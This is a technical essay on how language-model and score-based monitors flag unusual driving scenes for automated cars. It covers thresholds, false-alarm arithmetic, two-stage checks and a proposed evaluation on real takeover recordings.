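Every monitor in these experiments that gives a score needs a threshold to turn that score into an alarm. The gate in *BLUE* writes when its score exceeds 0.66. Ling and colleagues chose that number by dividing the scale into three equal parts for harmful, neutral and helpful, and found that any value from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well. This wide range makes the exact choice less important, but it doesn't measure the consequences of a missed or needless handover.

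A language model that answers only "normal" or "anomaly" still has a threshold, set implicitly by the wording of its prompt. A prompt to flag anything that might confuse the car will produce more alarms than a prompt to flag only immediate danger. Developers can change a numerical threshold by a known amount and measure the effect, but it is harder to predict the effect of changing "might" to "is likely to" in a prompt.

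They could also have the model rate its own confidence and hand over when the rating is low. Tests by Mammen and colleagues suggest that this would work poorly with the models they tried. On driving theory questions, the five models' uncertainty scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with results between 49.0 and 56.6, where 50 is chance. On simpler questions about the objects in a street scene, the results ranged from 51.7 to 67.0. Alpamayo, which Nvidia designed for driving, was one of the weaker models on the simpler questions by this measure.

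When a problem is rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 scenes require help, and that the fast check performs as well as the Mistral version did in simulation. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be real.

A second, slower check can remove many of these false alarms. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4, given text descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi, correctly chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and needlessly chose one in 10% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the car's alarms, about 85 of the real problems and 500 of the false ones would remain. One in seven alarms would then be real, which is a large improvement, but the two checks together would have missed 15 of the original 100 problems. They might also make the same mistakes, especially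 if both rely on the same object list.

How the car responds to an alarm should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is, as with roadworks. After an alarm from the fast check, the car might only ease off the accelerator, and it could request a takeover if the slow model confirmed the danger. Sending every fast alarm to a remote assistant would recreate the queue that formed in San Francisco during the power cut. Even light braking would annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind if the car did it for one scene in 20.

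The monitors in the table used language models released between 2020 and 2024, and newer ones should improve some of these numbers. A current model would probably recognise traffic lights on a truck more reliably, for example. But a car may still have to use a smaller model than a data centre can run. Mammen and colleagues compared only models with up to about 10 billion parameters, to limit delay and computing demands. A larger model in the cloud would depend on the car's mobile connection, and could not correct for an object missing from the data it received.

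### The missing test

Of the studies discussed here, only the work at BMW tested a monitor on recordings of real disengagements to see whether it would have fired before the person took over. Of the others, Zhou and colleagues came closest, because they started with real robotaxi records, but they rebuilt the cases in a simulator and used them for retraining. Greer and colleagues used real videos of hazards, but the videos involved no automated system that might have failed. The researchers who tested language-model monitors placed the anomalies on the road themselves, so they knew in advance what kind of scene they were looking for.

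A company with good logs could run the missing test without putting anyone at risk. It would apply the monitor to sensor data recorded before each takeover and during many hours of uneventful driving, then count the misses and false alarms and measure the seconds of warning. An expert would first have to remove the needless takeovers, because predicting that a nervous driver will intervene should not count as a success. The company would also have to include cases where the car made a mistake and nobody intervened.

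The Munich recordings would be enough for a first attempt but not for a firm result. They contain 24 takeovers that the van needed and 378 minutes of automated driving. Over that time, a monitor that checked the scene twice a second and had the same false-alarm rate as the better version of *DRARL* would still raise about 130 false alarms.
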